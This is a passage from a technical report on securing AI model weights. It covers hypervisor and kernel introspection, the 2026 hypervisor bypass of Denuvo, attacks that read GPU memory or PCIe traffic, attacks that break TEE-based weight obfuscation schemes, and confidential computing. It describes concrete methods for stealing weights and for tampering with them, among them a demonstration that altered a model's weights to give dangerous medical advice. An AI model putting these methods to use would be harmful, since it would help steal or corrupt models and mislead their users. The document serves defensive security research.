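An attacker who wants to do more, such as stepping through the code that handles a key, has to interfere with the program and then hide the interference. Most of the information he needs to falsify comes from the kernel, which writes the status files, reports the time and lists the running processes. Malware that hides itself this way is called a rootkit. *HyBIS* (Di Pietro, Franzoni and Lombardi, 2016) describes a common method on Windows, which keeps one list of processes for scheduling and another for tracking. A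 rootkit removes its own process from the tracking list, and the process keeps running but disappears from the tools that display that list. A model server that searched the list for a known debugger hidden this way would not find it. Di Pietro and colleagues conclude that nobody can trust detection tools that run inside an infected operating system.

A program can try to avoid relying on the kernel by reading a clock directly from the processor. Intel and AMD processors have an instruction that reads a counter of elapsed cycles, which works well for timing checks. But the kernel can set the processor to raise a fault whenever an ordinary program uses this instruction, and then return a different value.

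### How an attacker reaches the kernel

A machine's owner can often change its startup settings and run a kernel of their choice. An administrator on a traditional Linux system can load a kernel module unless lockdown prevents it. Attackers can also break in from outside. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) considers an intruder who enters a virtual machine through a network flaw or a tampered software package, takes over its kernel, and installs a rootkit that steals model weights.

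Windows normally loads a driver into its kernel only if the driver has a valid signature. An attacker with administrator rights can get around this by installing an old signed driver from a legitimate company that contains a known flaw, then using the flaw to read or change kernel memory. In 2016 the games company Capcom shipped a driver with *Street Fighter V* that let any program on the computer run code in the kernel. Capcom withdrew the driver, but its signature remained genuine, so anyone who had kept a copy could still try to install it on other computers. Microsoft now maintains a list of vulnerable drivers that Windows refuses to load, but the list covers only drivers whose flaws Microsoft knows about.

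### Two translations of every address

A hypervisor can do what the kernel does and can also read the kernel itself. Its translation tables lie beneath those of the guest, the operating system inside the virtual machine, so the processor translates each address twice. If *G* is the guest kernel's translation and *H* is the hypervisor's, a program's page *v* lies in this page of the real memory chips:

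*p* = *H*(*G*(*v*))

Suppose the guest kernel has placed a program's page 500 in guest page 72, and the hypervisor has placed guest page 72 in real page 9,310. The byte at position 40 of the program's page is then at position 40 of real page 9,310. The hypervisor already has *H* because it wrote the tables that define it. It can work out *G* because it can read guest memory, where the guest kernel keeps its tables.

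The guest cannot read *H*, so it cannot determine where its pages are actually stored or whether the hypervisor has also mapped them somewhere else. Memory from memfd_secret still has an entry in *H*, even though the guest kernel removes that memory from its own direct map.

### The semantic gap

The hypervisor can read every byte of a virtual machine's memory, but its tables don't show which process owns a page or whether the page holds weights, program code or nothing useful. Researchers call this difference between raw memory and its meaning the semantic gap.

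An introspection tool can find the model server's memory by reading the guest kernel's records. The kernel keeps a record for each process, with the process's name and the location of its translation tables. The tool follows the chain of records until it finds the model server, then uses that process's tables to collect its pages in the right order, since the pages that hold the weights can be scattered across memory.

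To read the records, the tool needs their layout, which varies between kernel versions, and their location, which modern systems randomise at each start. Linux is open source, so anyone can work out the layout. The Windows layout is harder to work out because Microsoft doesn't publish most of the system's internals. Di Pietro and colleagues use an existing forensic program, Rekall, which adapts to new Windows versions. Qu and colleagues find the randomised location on Arm processors from a register that the processor needs to handle interrupts, so they don't have to trust anything the guest supplies. An open-source library, LibVMI, provides the basic functions for such tools.

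A defender could try to hide the model server by removing it from the kernel's list of processes, as a rootkit would. HyBIS finds hidden processes by scanning all of memory for process records and comparing the results with the list. The translation tables are even harder to falsify, because the processor uses them to run the model server, which would crash if they were wrong.

Bridging the semantic gap is therefore mostly engineering work, which the attacker does once for each version of the operating system. Public tools already do much of this work for common systems.

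### Introspection from 2003 to 2014

Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum proposed virtual machine introspection in 2003 as a defence against intruders. An intruder who takes over a computer can disable a detector running on it, while a detector elsewhere on the network can observe little of what happens inside. A detector in the hypervisor has a full view of the machine and is isolated from the intruder. Qu and colleagues write that introspection from outside the virtual machine remains invisible even to attackers with full kernel privileges inside it. A thief who controls the hypervisor can use the same technique to inspect model weights, and a developer running the model inside the virtual machine can't see the inspection.

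Reading memory adds little overhead, but repeatedly copying a machine's entire memory adds a lot. HyBIS makes one full copy as Windows starts and later updates only the parts it needs, without suspending the virtual machine. Someone stealing model weights needs to copy the relevant pages only once.

SPIDER, a 2013 tool, used a hypervisor to set breakpoints that a program cannot find by reading its own code. *Designing Robust API Monitoring Solutions* (D'Elia, Nicchi and colleagues, 2020) explains how this works. The hypervisor keeps two versions of a page of code. When the processor fetches instructions to run, it gets the version with the breakpoint. When the program reads the page as data, for example to compute a hash, it gets the original, so the hash matches the expected value even though the processor is running different code.

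DRAKVUF, a malware analysis system from 2014, uses a variant of this method to record programs' requests to the kernel and their calls to a few selected library functions. D'Elia and colleagues note that tracing arbitrary library functions this way is harder, partly because Windows often doesn't load a page of library code until a program needs it. This may matter little to a model thief, because a model server has to call the kernel to open the encrypted file and usually to communicate with the GPU driver, and the thief can tell from those calls when the weights are in memory.

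Breakpoints slow the program more than plain reads do because the processor has to switch to the hypervisor and back each time the program reaches one. If each round trip takes about a microsecond, which is realistic, a thousand a second would use 0.1% of one core's time, and a million would use all of it. An attacker who needs only a few breakpoints during model loading would hardly slow the program, but one who traced every function call would slow it a lot and be easier to detect.

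D'Elia and colleagues tested whether a program could detect different kinds of tracing. Their test program checked that it was using the correct addresses to call Windows functions, and that the first 8 bytes of each function matched the copy on disk. They tried six tracing systems, including their own. Three altered the program's address table or the library code, and one of the two checks detected each of them. Neither check detected the other three, which used virtualisation, emulation or a technique that translates the program's code as it runs. The test is fair evidence against code checks, but it didn't include timing checks, which are a better way to detect a hypervisor.

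### Looking for the hypervisor

On Intel and AMD processors, a program can check for a hypervisor with the CPUID instruction, which returns the processor's model and features. One bit of the result is reserved to indicate that a hypervisor is present, but the hypervisor can intercept the instruction and clear that bit.

The interception takes time, which gives the program another way to detect the hypervisor. CPUID takes about a hundred cycles on a bare machine and usually more than a thousand when the processor has to switch to a hypervisor. The hypervisor can subtract the difference from the cycle counter, but the program can then compare the counter with another clock, such as a loop that counts on a different core. The hypervisor has to falsify that clock too, and each additional clock makes it harder to keep the false readings consistent.

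In 2016 Michael Brengel, Michael Backes and Christian Rossow tested timing methods of this kind on machines including 240 nodes of PlanetLab, a research network. They reported high accuracy and also detected virtualisation in more than 30 malware-analysis systems. Such methods can therefore work quite well for detecting whether a hypervisor is present.

A model server in a cloud will almost always detect a hypervisor. A rented virtual machine runs on one whether or not anyone is stealing the weights, so a positive result is not evidence of theft. The customer needs to know whether the hypervisor is reading the server's memory. A plain read requires no extra switches between the virtual machine and the hypervisor, so it leaves the timing of the program's instructions largely unchanged. Hardware can solve this problem by blocking the hypervisor's access to a virtual machine's memory, as Arm's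 design for confidential computing does.

Hypervisors are common on home computers too. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* notes that Windows 11 PCs normally run on top of Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V. An app that refused to start under any hypervisor would lock out legitimate users. It could make an exception for Hyper-V, but a hostile hypervisor can report Hyper-V's name.

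Hypervisor detection is more useful on a machine that should have no hypervisor, such as a customer's server on which the developer's contract forbids virtualisation. Finding a hypervisor there is a warning sign, but an attacker could still be in the kernel even if the check finds none.

### How a hypervisor bypassed Denuvo

In 2026, game pirates gave a large public demonstration of how to feed false answers to software checks. Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which Irdeto sells to game publishers, has protected PC games since 2014. It takes a fingerprint of the player's hardware, limits the number of activations and periodically contacts Denuvo's servers. According to Tom's Hardware, it installs no driver and runs with the privileges of an ordinary application.

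Pirates used to crack Denuvo by finding and removing its checks in each game, which could take months. In December 2025, a group called MKDev published a proof of concept for *Persona 5 Royal* that left the checks in place. The player installs a small hypervisor, and Windows then runs on top of it. According to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*, the hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's processor instructions and returns false data, so the game runs as if the checks had passed. TechSpot reports that Denuvo's own code stays untouched. Checking that code for alterations would therefore not have revealed the bypass.

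The method spread quickly because it took far less work than a crack. By March 2026, pirates had bypassed some new games within hours of release. Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end*, cites a community tally that lists every known PC game with Denuvo as cracked or bypassed, except a few virtual-reality titles.

To use the bypass, players had to turn off much of Windows' own security. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked, company promises countermeasures against new DRM bypasses* lists the protections:

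| What players turned off | What it normally does |
|---|---|
| Virtualization-Based Security | Uses a hypervisor to keep security functions separate from the rest of Windows |
| Credential Guard | Keeps login details in an isolated container |
| Driver Signature Enforcement | Rejects drivers without an approved signature |
| Memory Integrity | Keeps unsigned code out of the kernel and prevents changes to signed code |

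Players also had to disable Hyper-V, because the new hypervisor had to run in its place beneath Windows. The first version required them to turn off Secure Boot too, but later versions did not. The pirates supplied scripts to switch the other protections off before a game and on again afterwards.

These protections are designed to keep untrusted code out of the layers below an application. The computer's owner wanted the bypass there and had the authority to turn the protections off, so they did not stop it. A model developer who ships weights to a customer's machine has the same problem if the customer controls the security settings. An intruder in someone else's data centre would have to defeat the protections or gain the authority to change the settings.

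### Irdeto's response

In March 2026 Irdeto told TorrentFreak that it was working on updated versions for the affected games and that they wouldn't slow the games down. It also ruled out moving Denuvo into the hypervisor layer or deeper into the kernel. Its spokesman, Daniel Butschek, warned that the bypass gave a homemade hypervisor broad control of the player's computer, and some of the pirates gave similar warnings.

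TorrentFreak suggested that Denuvo could look for a foreign hypervisor by checking processor identifiers or measuring delays. Kirigiri, who releases the bypasses, argued that Denuvo could never properly detect them while running on top of Windows. That claim is probably too strong, given how well timing tests have worked. But Denuvo would have to distinguish the pirates' hypervisor from Microsoft's on millions of different PCs, and each time it mistook Microsoft's for the pirates', it would lock out a paying customer. According to TechSpot, one game, *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, took the pirates days instead of hours, apparently because its protection was somewhat harder to defeat.

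In April, a developer of the bypass noticed a new requirement in several games from the publisher 2K. According to Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone*, players of titles such as *NBA 2K26* now had to renew an authorisation token online every 14 days. Insider Gaming quotes a claim that the hypervisor cannot imitate this check. This is right about the server, since a hypervisor on the player's PC cannot control what a remote server decides. But the game still has to examine the token on the player's machine, where pirates can interfere with it. The check also inconveniences honest players who are offline for more than two weeks.

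PlayGround.ru's *Вышли новые версии гипервизор-обхода Denuvo для Assassin's Creed Shadows и Crimson Desert* reported updated versions of the bypass for two games in August, covering both AMD and Intel processors.

On 14 September, Irdeto's Denuvo filed a lawsuit in California against an anonymous cracker known as voices38, accusing him of defeating its protection in 26 games. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo sues anonymous game cracker ‘voices38’ over alleged DRM circumvention* explains that the case rests on the American law against breaking digital locks, because Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in the games. Voices38 removes Denuvo's code and doesn't use the hypervisor method. But about two weeks after the lawsuit was filed, DenuvOwO, the group behind most of the hypervisor releases, reportedly disbanded because of it. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte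 an*, puts the group's total at more than 60 games.

The technique will probably outlast the group. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* expects others to replicate the work fairly easily because it relied on common open-source tools. Sobiraj mentions a forum user who suspects that every release includes the bypass's source code. In October, GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* reported that Valve and Reddit had refused to hand over account data without a court order and that the court had not yet ruled. So far, the lawsuit seems to have disrupted the bypass more than any technical change to Denuvo has.

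### Running a game and copying a model

The pirates had a harder task than a weight thief in one respect, because they needed the game to run on each player's computer with the protection still active. Their hypervisor had to keep returning the answers the protection expected for as long as someone played. Early versions were unstable on some Intel processors, and a game update could require a new version of the bypass. A weight thief doesn't have to satisfy any of the program's checks. He can let the model server run normally and copy the weights from its memory once.

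Online renewal also protects model weights less well than it protects games. A publisher can refuse a token to a pirated game because the game still contains code that requests one. Copied weights contain no such code, and the thief can load them into his own inference software. A remote server can protect a model only before the theft, by withholding the decryption key from untrusted machines.

In another respect the pirates had it easier, because they owned their computers. The Denuvo case is good evidence that software checks fail once an attacker controls the hypervisor. In a well-run data centre, gaining that control is likely to be the main obstacle, and the case provides no evidence about how hard that is.

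An attacker who controls the kernel or hypervisor still has to read the right memory at the right time. If a model server erases its main-memory copy of the weights after startup, he won't find them there later. He could wait for the next startup or restart the virtual machine, provided the key server will release the key again. Otherwise he has to get the weights from the GPU.

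## Weights in GPU memory: how they are read and how software scrambles them

An attacker has much longer to find the weights on the GPU than in main memory, because the weights stay in HBM for as long as the service runs. Serving programs also tend to store them in large contiguous regions that follow the order of the model's layers, so someone who copies the raw bytes can often tell which bytes belong to which layer.

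Developers can scramble the locations of the weights in GPU memory, which hides their order but leaves every weight readable. They can also obfuscate the weights and store in protected hardware the secret needed to recover them, but researchers have broken many of the obfuscation methods that are fast enough to use.

### Why serving software keeps weights in order

A GPU has its own virtual addresses and translation tables. Its pages are often 2 MB, far larger than those in main memory, so a 16 GB model fills only about 7,600 of them.

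vLLM, a popular serving program, leaves the management of GPU memory to PyTorch, a framework for building and running neural networks. Asking the GPU for memory takes time, so PyTorch reserves a large region at once and hands out pieces of it. The program loads the layers one after another, and each layer gets the next free piece. Jain and colleagues measured how often a range of virtual addresses lay on neighbouring physical pages. The figure was 91.41% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 95.57% for Qwen 3 with 14 billion.

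Each training step changes the weights, so a slow copy made during training would mix old and new values. Once the model is in service, the weights stay fixed, so a thief can copy them slowly without this problem.

### How attackers read GPU memory

Hermes, a 2021 attack, records traffic on PCIe, the usual connection between processor and GPU. Someone with physical access inserts a recording device and captures the weights as the server loads them. Hermes then rebuilds the layers from the memory addresses in the packets and the order of the transfers. According to Jain and colleagues, it can recover a model without loss, runs no code on the server and leaves no trace in its logs. But the device has to be in place when the weights cross the connection, which normally happens only at startup.

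TunnelS reads HBM over PCIe while the model is running, using bandwidth that inference leaves idle. Jain and colleagues measured a server's PCIe traffic on a connection that can carry 32 GB per second. Traffic peaked at 6 GB per second during loading and was lower afterwards. The attacker uses a modified GPU driver on another host, and so doesn't need to interrupt the service or run code on the victim's machine.

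In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered models from saved copies of main memory and GPU memory. They built their tool, AiP, for forensic investigators who need to examine a model exactly as it was when, for example, a self-driving car crashed. AiP searches the main-memory copy for the Python object that represents the whole model. It then follows that object's references to each layer, reads the shapes and locations of the layer's tensors, and collects the weights from whichever memory holds them. AiP recovered all 30 test models exactly, taking up to six hours. The largest model had about 94 million parameters.

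Oygenblik and colleagues consider it impossible to tell from GPU memory alone where one tensor ends and the next begins, while Jain and colleagues think the raw bytes are enough because the layout is regular. They probably disagree because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the model's architecture knows the size of every tensor, and can work out where each one starts if they are stored in order. Many architectures are public, and Jain and colleagues assume in their tests that the attacker knows the target model's architecture.

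An attacker who can run a program on the same GPU may be able to reach memory that the program is not allowed to access. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that charge leaks from neighbouring cells and flips their bits. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that researchers at two American universities used this method to gain kernel-level access to Linux machines. In some cases, they could read and write both GPU memory and main memory at will.

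NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory against earlier Rowhammer attacks. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, a newer one, GPUThor, gets past error correction on four workstation cards and lets an ordinary GPU program take administrator control of the host. The attack is easy to notice, though, because with error correction on it forced one card to reset every two hours, and within a day the card flagged itself for replacement. These attacks were on cards with GDDR6 memory, not the HBM used in the largest data-centre GPUs.

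Attackers can also reach a model's weights through the hardware that manages a server. In 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack through a server's management controller or its data processing unit, a small computer on a chip that helps run data centres. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another demonstration, a model told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

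The attacker generally needs network access to one of these devices, and someone must have turned off certain security settings. Nvidia replied that it had found nothing the industry didn't already know about, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium answered that the protections work only if operators configure and use them properly. The demonstration focused mainly on changing a model's answers. An attacker with this access can also read memory, but Scripps News gives no figures for copying a whole model.

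### How CloakLM scrambles the layout

CloakLM is a defence against people who get raw copies of GPU memory or PCIe traffic from outside the serving program. Jain and colleagues added it to vLLM and PyTorch with about 300 lines of code, and it doesn't alter the model's calculations. It has three parts:

- **Extra bus traffic.** CloakLM fills the PCIe connection with useless reads and writes. This leaves less capacity for an attacker's copying and adds noise to any recording. Inference needs little of the connection once the weights have loaded, so the service doesn't slow down noticeably.
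- **Shuffled layers.** Before the weights cross the connection, CloakLM chooses a random order for the layers and loads them in that order. Someone who records the traffic still gets every weight, unless the hardware encrypts the connection, but can't tell from the sequence or the addresses which layer comes first.
- **Remapped pages.** CloakLM assigns the 2 MB pages of each tensor to randomly chosen physical pages. Three consecutive pages might end up in physical pages 818, 62 and 3,016. The GPU's translation tables keep track of them, so vLLM can still use the tensor as if it were in one piece. CloakLM can repeat this shuffle while the service is running.

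Scattering the pages hardly affects speed, because a GPU fetches weights through many parallel requests and doesn't require consecutive pages to be adjacent in memory. The data within each page also stays in its original order.

| Measurement | Default | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Address ranges on neighbouring physical pages, Llama 3.1 8B | 91.41% | 2.38% |
| The same, Qwen 3 14B | 95.57% | 1.57% |
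| Rebuilding a model from a memory dump in about eight hours | Up to 11 GB | Failed at 64 MB |
| Copying 48 GB over PCIe | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from emulated PCIe traffic | About 0.9 | About 0.5 |

Jain and colleagues ran these tests on NVIDIA L40S cards. They call the cards' memory HBM, but the L40S uses GDDR6. This probably makes little difference to the layout results, since page mapping works much the same way on both.

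The delays at startup are small. Scattering the pages took about 1.6 seconds on a single GPU and had no measurable effect on the time per pass afterwards. The extra traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of an 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to that of a 30-billion-parameter model.

Repeated shuffling adds more overhead. Jain and colleagues report stable performance with one shuffle every 1,500 passes, but worse performance when shuffles are more frequent. At 50 passes a second, 1,500 passes take 30 seconds. If each shuffle stopped the service for 1.6 seconds, as the first one does, the service would be down about 5% of the time. That may be acceptable for a valuable model, but it isn't negligible.

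Slowing the copying also gives only modest protection. At 8 minutes for 48 GB, copying a 16 GB model takes less than 3 minutes, and its weights may stay on the card for weeks. The extra traffic does not slow an attacker who reads the memory over a different connection, such as the one between GPUs.

The Hermes result is the weakest of the set. Recording PCIe traffic takes special hardware, so Jain and colleagues emulated it by logging each transfer in software and generating the traffic that a recording device would have captured. The model was a small neural network that sorted its inputs into two classes, so an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shuffling the layers was enough to lower the accuracy to 0.5, but the attack still relied on the original layer order, and an attacker who knew about the shuffle would use a different method.

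### Whether page contents could reveal the order

Jain and colleagues set CloakLM the demanding goal of making it take more effort to rebuild the model than to train an equivalent one. Their memory-dump test is weak evidence that CloakLM meets this goal, because the attack only grouped neighbouring pages into segments and tried the segments in different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. Once CloakLM has scattered the pages, any search that simply tries these orders will fail.

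CloakLM moves the weights without changing them, so each 2 MB page still holds about a million plaintext 16-bit weights. A thief could try to use these values to sort the pages. Jain and colleagues didn't test this attack, so the argument that follows is analysis rather than a measured result.

In Llama 3.1 8B, many of the matrices have rows of 4,096 weights, and a page holds exactly 256 such rows. All the rows of a matrix receive the same inputs, and trained models tend to give some inputs consistently larger weights than others. Pages from the same matrix should therefore have large and small values in similar positions. Comparing every pair of pages in a 16 GB model takes about 29 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

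Sorting the pages this way may not be enough, because neighbouring layers can look alike, some matrices have rows that cross page boundaries, and the attacker still has to order the pages within each matrix. But he could solve these problems one matrix at a time, instead of searching through the possible page orders for the whole model.

Putting the stolen pages back in order is much easier if the developer made the model by fine-tuning a public one, that is, by training its published weights a little further. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the attacker can compare each page with the public model and place it where it matches best.

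The closest evidence comes from an attack on a different defence. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) matched the shuffled columns of protected weight matrices to those of the public models they came from, and recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the correct positions. Whole pages of unaltered weights should be easier to match, because these columns were far shorter than a page, often only 768 weights, and the defence had altered their values as well as their order. A company that trains its model from scratch and never publishes a related one is better protected, because a thief has nothing to compare the pages with.

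Shuffling repeatedly doesn't solve this problem, since a page has the same contents wherever it moves. If one shuffle happens halfway through a copy, the attacker misses about a quarter of the pages, because they move from the part he hasn't copied yet into the part he has. But he can copy the memory again and recognise the pages he already has. If a shuffle happened halfway through every copy, he could expect to be missing less than one page of a 16 GB model after seven copies.

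A complete dump of GPU memory might include the correct order of the pages, because NVIDIA's driver normally stores the GPU's translation tables there, and those tables record where each page went. Jain and colleagues assume that attackers can't read these tables, but don't explain what would keep the tables out of a full dump.

They also exclude anyone who has compromised the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware. They have to, because anyone who controls the host can read the weights in the right order through the serving program's own virtual addresses. CloakLM is thus a low-overhead way to stop existing tools that work from outside the host. It is not known how long CloakLM would delay someone who wrote a tool to defeat it.

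### Disguising the weights and keeping a secret in a TEE

The owner of a phone or PC controls the host, so scrambling the layout is of little use there. Researchers have tried to protect the weights on these devices with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that hardware or a small trusted layer isolates from the main operating system. Thistle's design uses one such environment, Arm TrustZone.

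TEEs on such devices are usually too small and slow to run a whole language model. *NNSplitter* (2023) cites a secure memory limit of about 10 MB for trusted applications. Xiong (2025), in *LoRO*, reports a 112-fold slowdown when everything runs in a TEE. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), these limits are why most designs split the work. The TEE does the light calculations, and an ordinary GPU multiplies the large matrices.

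The GPU must not get the real weights, so the TEE gives it a disguised version. For a layer with input *X* and weight matrix *W*, the TEE picks a random matrix *R* of the same size as *W* and gives the GPU *W* + *R*. The GPU returns *X*(*W* + *R*), which equals *XW* + *XR*. The TEE subtracts *XR* to get the correct result, *XW*.

This hides the weights very well, but it doesn't save any work, because the TEE needs as many multiplications to calculate *XR* as it would to calculate *XW*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 16.8 million per token.

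Practical designs therefore use disguises that the TEE can remove cheaply. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that seven published schemes use only four basic disguises, alone or together:

| Disguise | What the GPU gets | How the TEE corrects the result | What the GPU's owner can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
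| Reordering | The columns of *W* in a secret order | It puts the outputs back in order | Every column |
| Scaling | Each column multiplied by a secret number | It divides each output by that number | The direction of every column |
| Sparse mask | *W* with a few changed entries | It subtracts the effect of those entries | Nearly all the weights |
| Low-rank mask | *W* plus a mask built from a few secret columns | It subtracts a product that takes little work | Everything outside the few directions of the mask |

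The simplest low-rank mask adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column of *W*. Removing it from a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 8,200 multiplications per token, roughly 2,000 times fewer than removing a fully random mask. Removal takes so little computation because the mask contains so little randomness, and attackers exploit the same lack of randomness.

### Why reordering and scaling fail

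*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats each column of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. Reordering the columns changes an arrow's position in the matrix, and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction. For example, doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which is twice as long but points the same way.

The ArrowMatch attack targets models fine-tuned from public ones. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction of each column of weights, so the attacker compares each disguised column with every column of the public model and picks the one closest in direction. The matches reveal the secret order of the columns. The attacker then corrects the columns' lengths by training the rebuilt model on data collected by querying the protected model. This takes a dataset less than 1% the size of the original training set.

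Wang and colleagues tested five existing methods of disguising weights on versions of BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, all small models by today's standards. The stolen models performed 1.67 times as well as those built by an attacker who could only query the original. Without any disguise the ratio was 1.70, so the methods gave almost no protection.

One scheme they reviewed, GroupCover, did change the directions by mixing columns in groups. But the TEE must do much more computation to undo the mixing, which removes much of the benefit of using the GPU.

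### ArrowCloak and the attacks on it

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence of their own, ArrowCloak. It replaces each column *w* with

*pw* + *qv*

where *p* and *q* are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and *v* is a secret column that is the same for the whole matrix. Adding *qv* turns each arrow in a way the attacker can't predict. ArrowCloak then reorders the columns. In their tests, ArrowMatch did only slightly better against it than against a model entirely inside a TEE, and inference was 2.83 times faster than with the whole model inside.

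Wang and colleagues also argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem on which modern cryptography relies. Liu and colleagues showed in August 2026 that this argument was backwards. To prove the scheme secure, Wang and colleagues needed to show that anyone who broke it could also solve Learning with Errors, but they had shown only that the scheme could be written in a similar form. The numbers in their scheme also lacked the randomness that the problem requires.

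A bad proof doesn't make a scheme easy to break, but Liu and colleagues broke it too. Their attack uses the fact that every column contains some of the same *v*:

1. The attacker applies singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which a matrix varies most. The strongest direction is approximately that of *v*.
2. He removes everything along that direction from both the disguised columns and the public model's columns.
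3. He matches what remains by direction, much as ArrowMatch does, and requires that each column have exactly one partner.
4. He estimates *p* and *q* for each pair and reverses the disguise.

The attack needs only the disguised weights and the public model, with no queries to the protected model and no training data. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points.

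A designer could use more than one secret column. Liu and colleagues tried this on a version of BERT that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The rebuilt model agreed with the original 95.53% of the time with 64 secret columns, but 48.05% of the time with 512, which is about chance. Even with 512, the attack recovered 99.98% of the column order.

A large enough mask protects what the model has learned, but removing it takes the TEE extra computation. Many of BERT's matrices have 768 rows and columns, so applying one takes about 590,000 multiplications per token. Removing a mask with 512 secret columns from one of them takes about 786,000, so the TEE would do less work if it multiplied the real weights itself.

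### Changing the disguise during use

Some designs replace the disguise every few rounds so that an attacker can't keep studying the same one. But each new disguise gives the device's owner another view of the same weights. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues exploited this with an attack called Collapse, which compares at least four of these views.

Collapse first works out which columns in different views come from the same original column. It takes a set of columns from each of two views and counts the independent directions among them all. Suppose each set has 32 columns and each mask uses two secret columns. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the count is 36, with 32 from the weights and 2 from each mask. If some of the original columns differ, the count is higher. By swapping columns and counting again, the attacker can match them all.

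The attacker can then compare the matched views. Because the weights stay the same while the masks change from view to view, he can identify the masks and subtract them. Finally, he uses the public model to restore the columns' original order and a small amount of data to correct the remaining errors.

Zhou and colleagues built accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak and by two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO. Xiong had reported in 2025 that, with LoRO, a stolen model was no more accurate than one built by querying the original, with a slowdown of only 1.49 times. That result held against the attacks available then, but Zhou and colleagues' attack overturned it less than a year later.

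Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which mixes columns with one another and alters the rows too. In tests on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it reduced the average accuracy of stolen models to that of models built only by querying the original. But they tested it only against Collapse, without adapting the attack to the new disguise, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak looked just as good when its designers had tested it only against ArrowMatch.

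Wang, Guan and colleagues find in *SLIM* that, across the field, schemes with security guarantees are slow because they exchange data with the TEE so often, and the fast ones are insecure. They propose a framework meant to be both secure and fast.

All three attacks rely on a public model to restore the order of the columns, so they don't show that a thief could rebuild a model trained from scratch. The part of Collapse that removes the masks should still work against such a model, because it needs only several views of the same weights. But the columns would still be in an unknown order and at unknown scales, and the thief would need another way to fit them together.

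## Hardware-isolated execution and the attacks on it

Confidential computing blocks the host's operator from reading the model's memory, whereas scrambling or disguising the weights leaves the operator in control of the machine. The processor stops the hypervisor from reading a protected virtual machine's memory, and a GPU in confidential mode blocks outside access to the weights in HBM. An ordinary model server can run inside the protected virtual machine.

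Hardware has to enforce isolation because software can't protect itself from the layers beneath it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives the example of a kernel module that isolates a process but could be disabled by another kernel module. But researchers have also broken hardware isolation, both with software alone and with a $50 device on the memory bus.

### How a confidential virtual machine shuts out the host

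A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory and registers the hypervisor cannot read. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Arm has designed a version called CCA, but Qu and colleagues note that no commercial hardware supports it yet. Intel's older SGX isolates part of a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) states that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key. The host's software never has that key, so a memory dump taken from the hypervisor contains no readable weights.

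Besides encrypting memory, the processor checks who owns each page. The hypervisor still controls which physical page holds each of the guest's pages, so with encryption alone it could replace a page with an older encrypted copy of it, and the program would continue with outdated data. AMD's processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page and where in that machine's memory it belongs, and they block the hypervisor from changing the page. Arm's design assigns every page to one of four "worlds" and checks the assignment on each access. The hypervisor's world cannot access the pages of confidential virtual machines.

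When the hypervisor interrupts a confidential virtual machine, the hardware also protects the saved registers, so the hypervisor can't read a key from them. Nor can it use breakpoints, traces or performance counters from outside the virtual machine. Together, these measures prevent a hypervisor from using ordinary introspection to read a model server unnoticed.

The kernel inside the virtual machine can still access the model server's memory. An intruder who takes over that kernel can read the weights, so the operating system's own controls are still useful there. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the weights inaccessible even to the company that owns them. That requires a virtual machine with no administrator login, because an administrator could copy the weights.

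### Attestation and the release of the key

Isolating memory doesn't protect the weights if the host's operator can start an altered virtual machine that sends them out. Attestation lets the model's owner check what is running before sending the decryption key.

As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each component before running it. It combines these hashes in a register that software can extend but not set to a value of its choice. If the register holds *r* and the next component has the hash *m*, the new value is

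*r*′ = hash(*r* ∥ *m*)

where ∥ means that one value follows the other. The final result depends on every component and on their order. If someone replaces the kernel, the result changes, and no component that runs later can restore the expected value.

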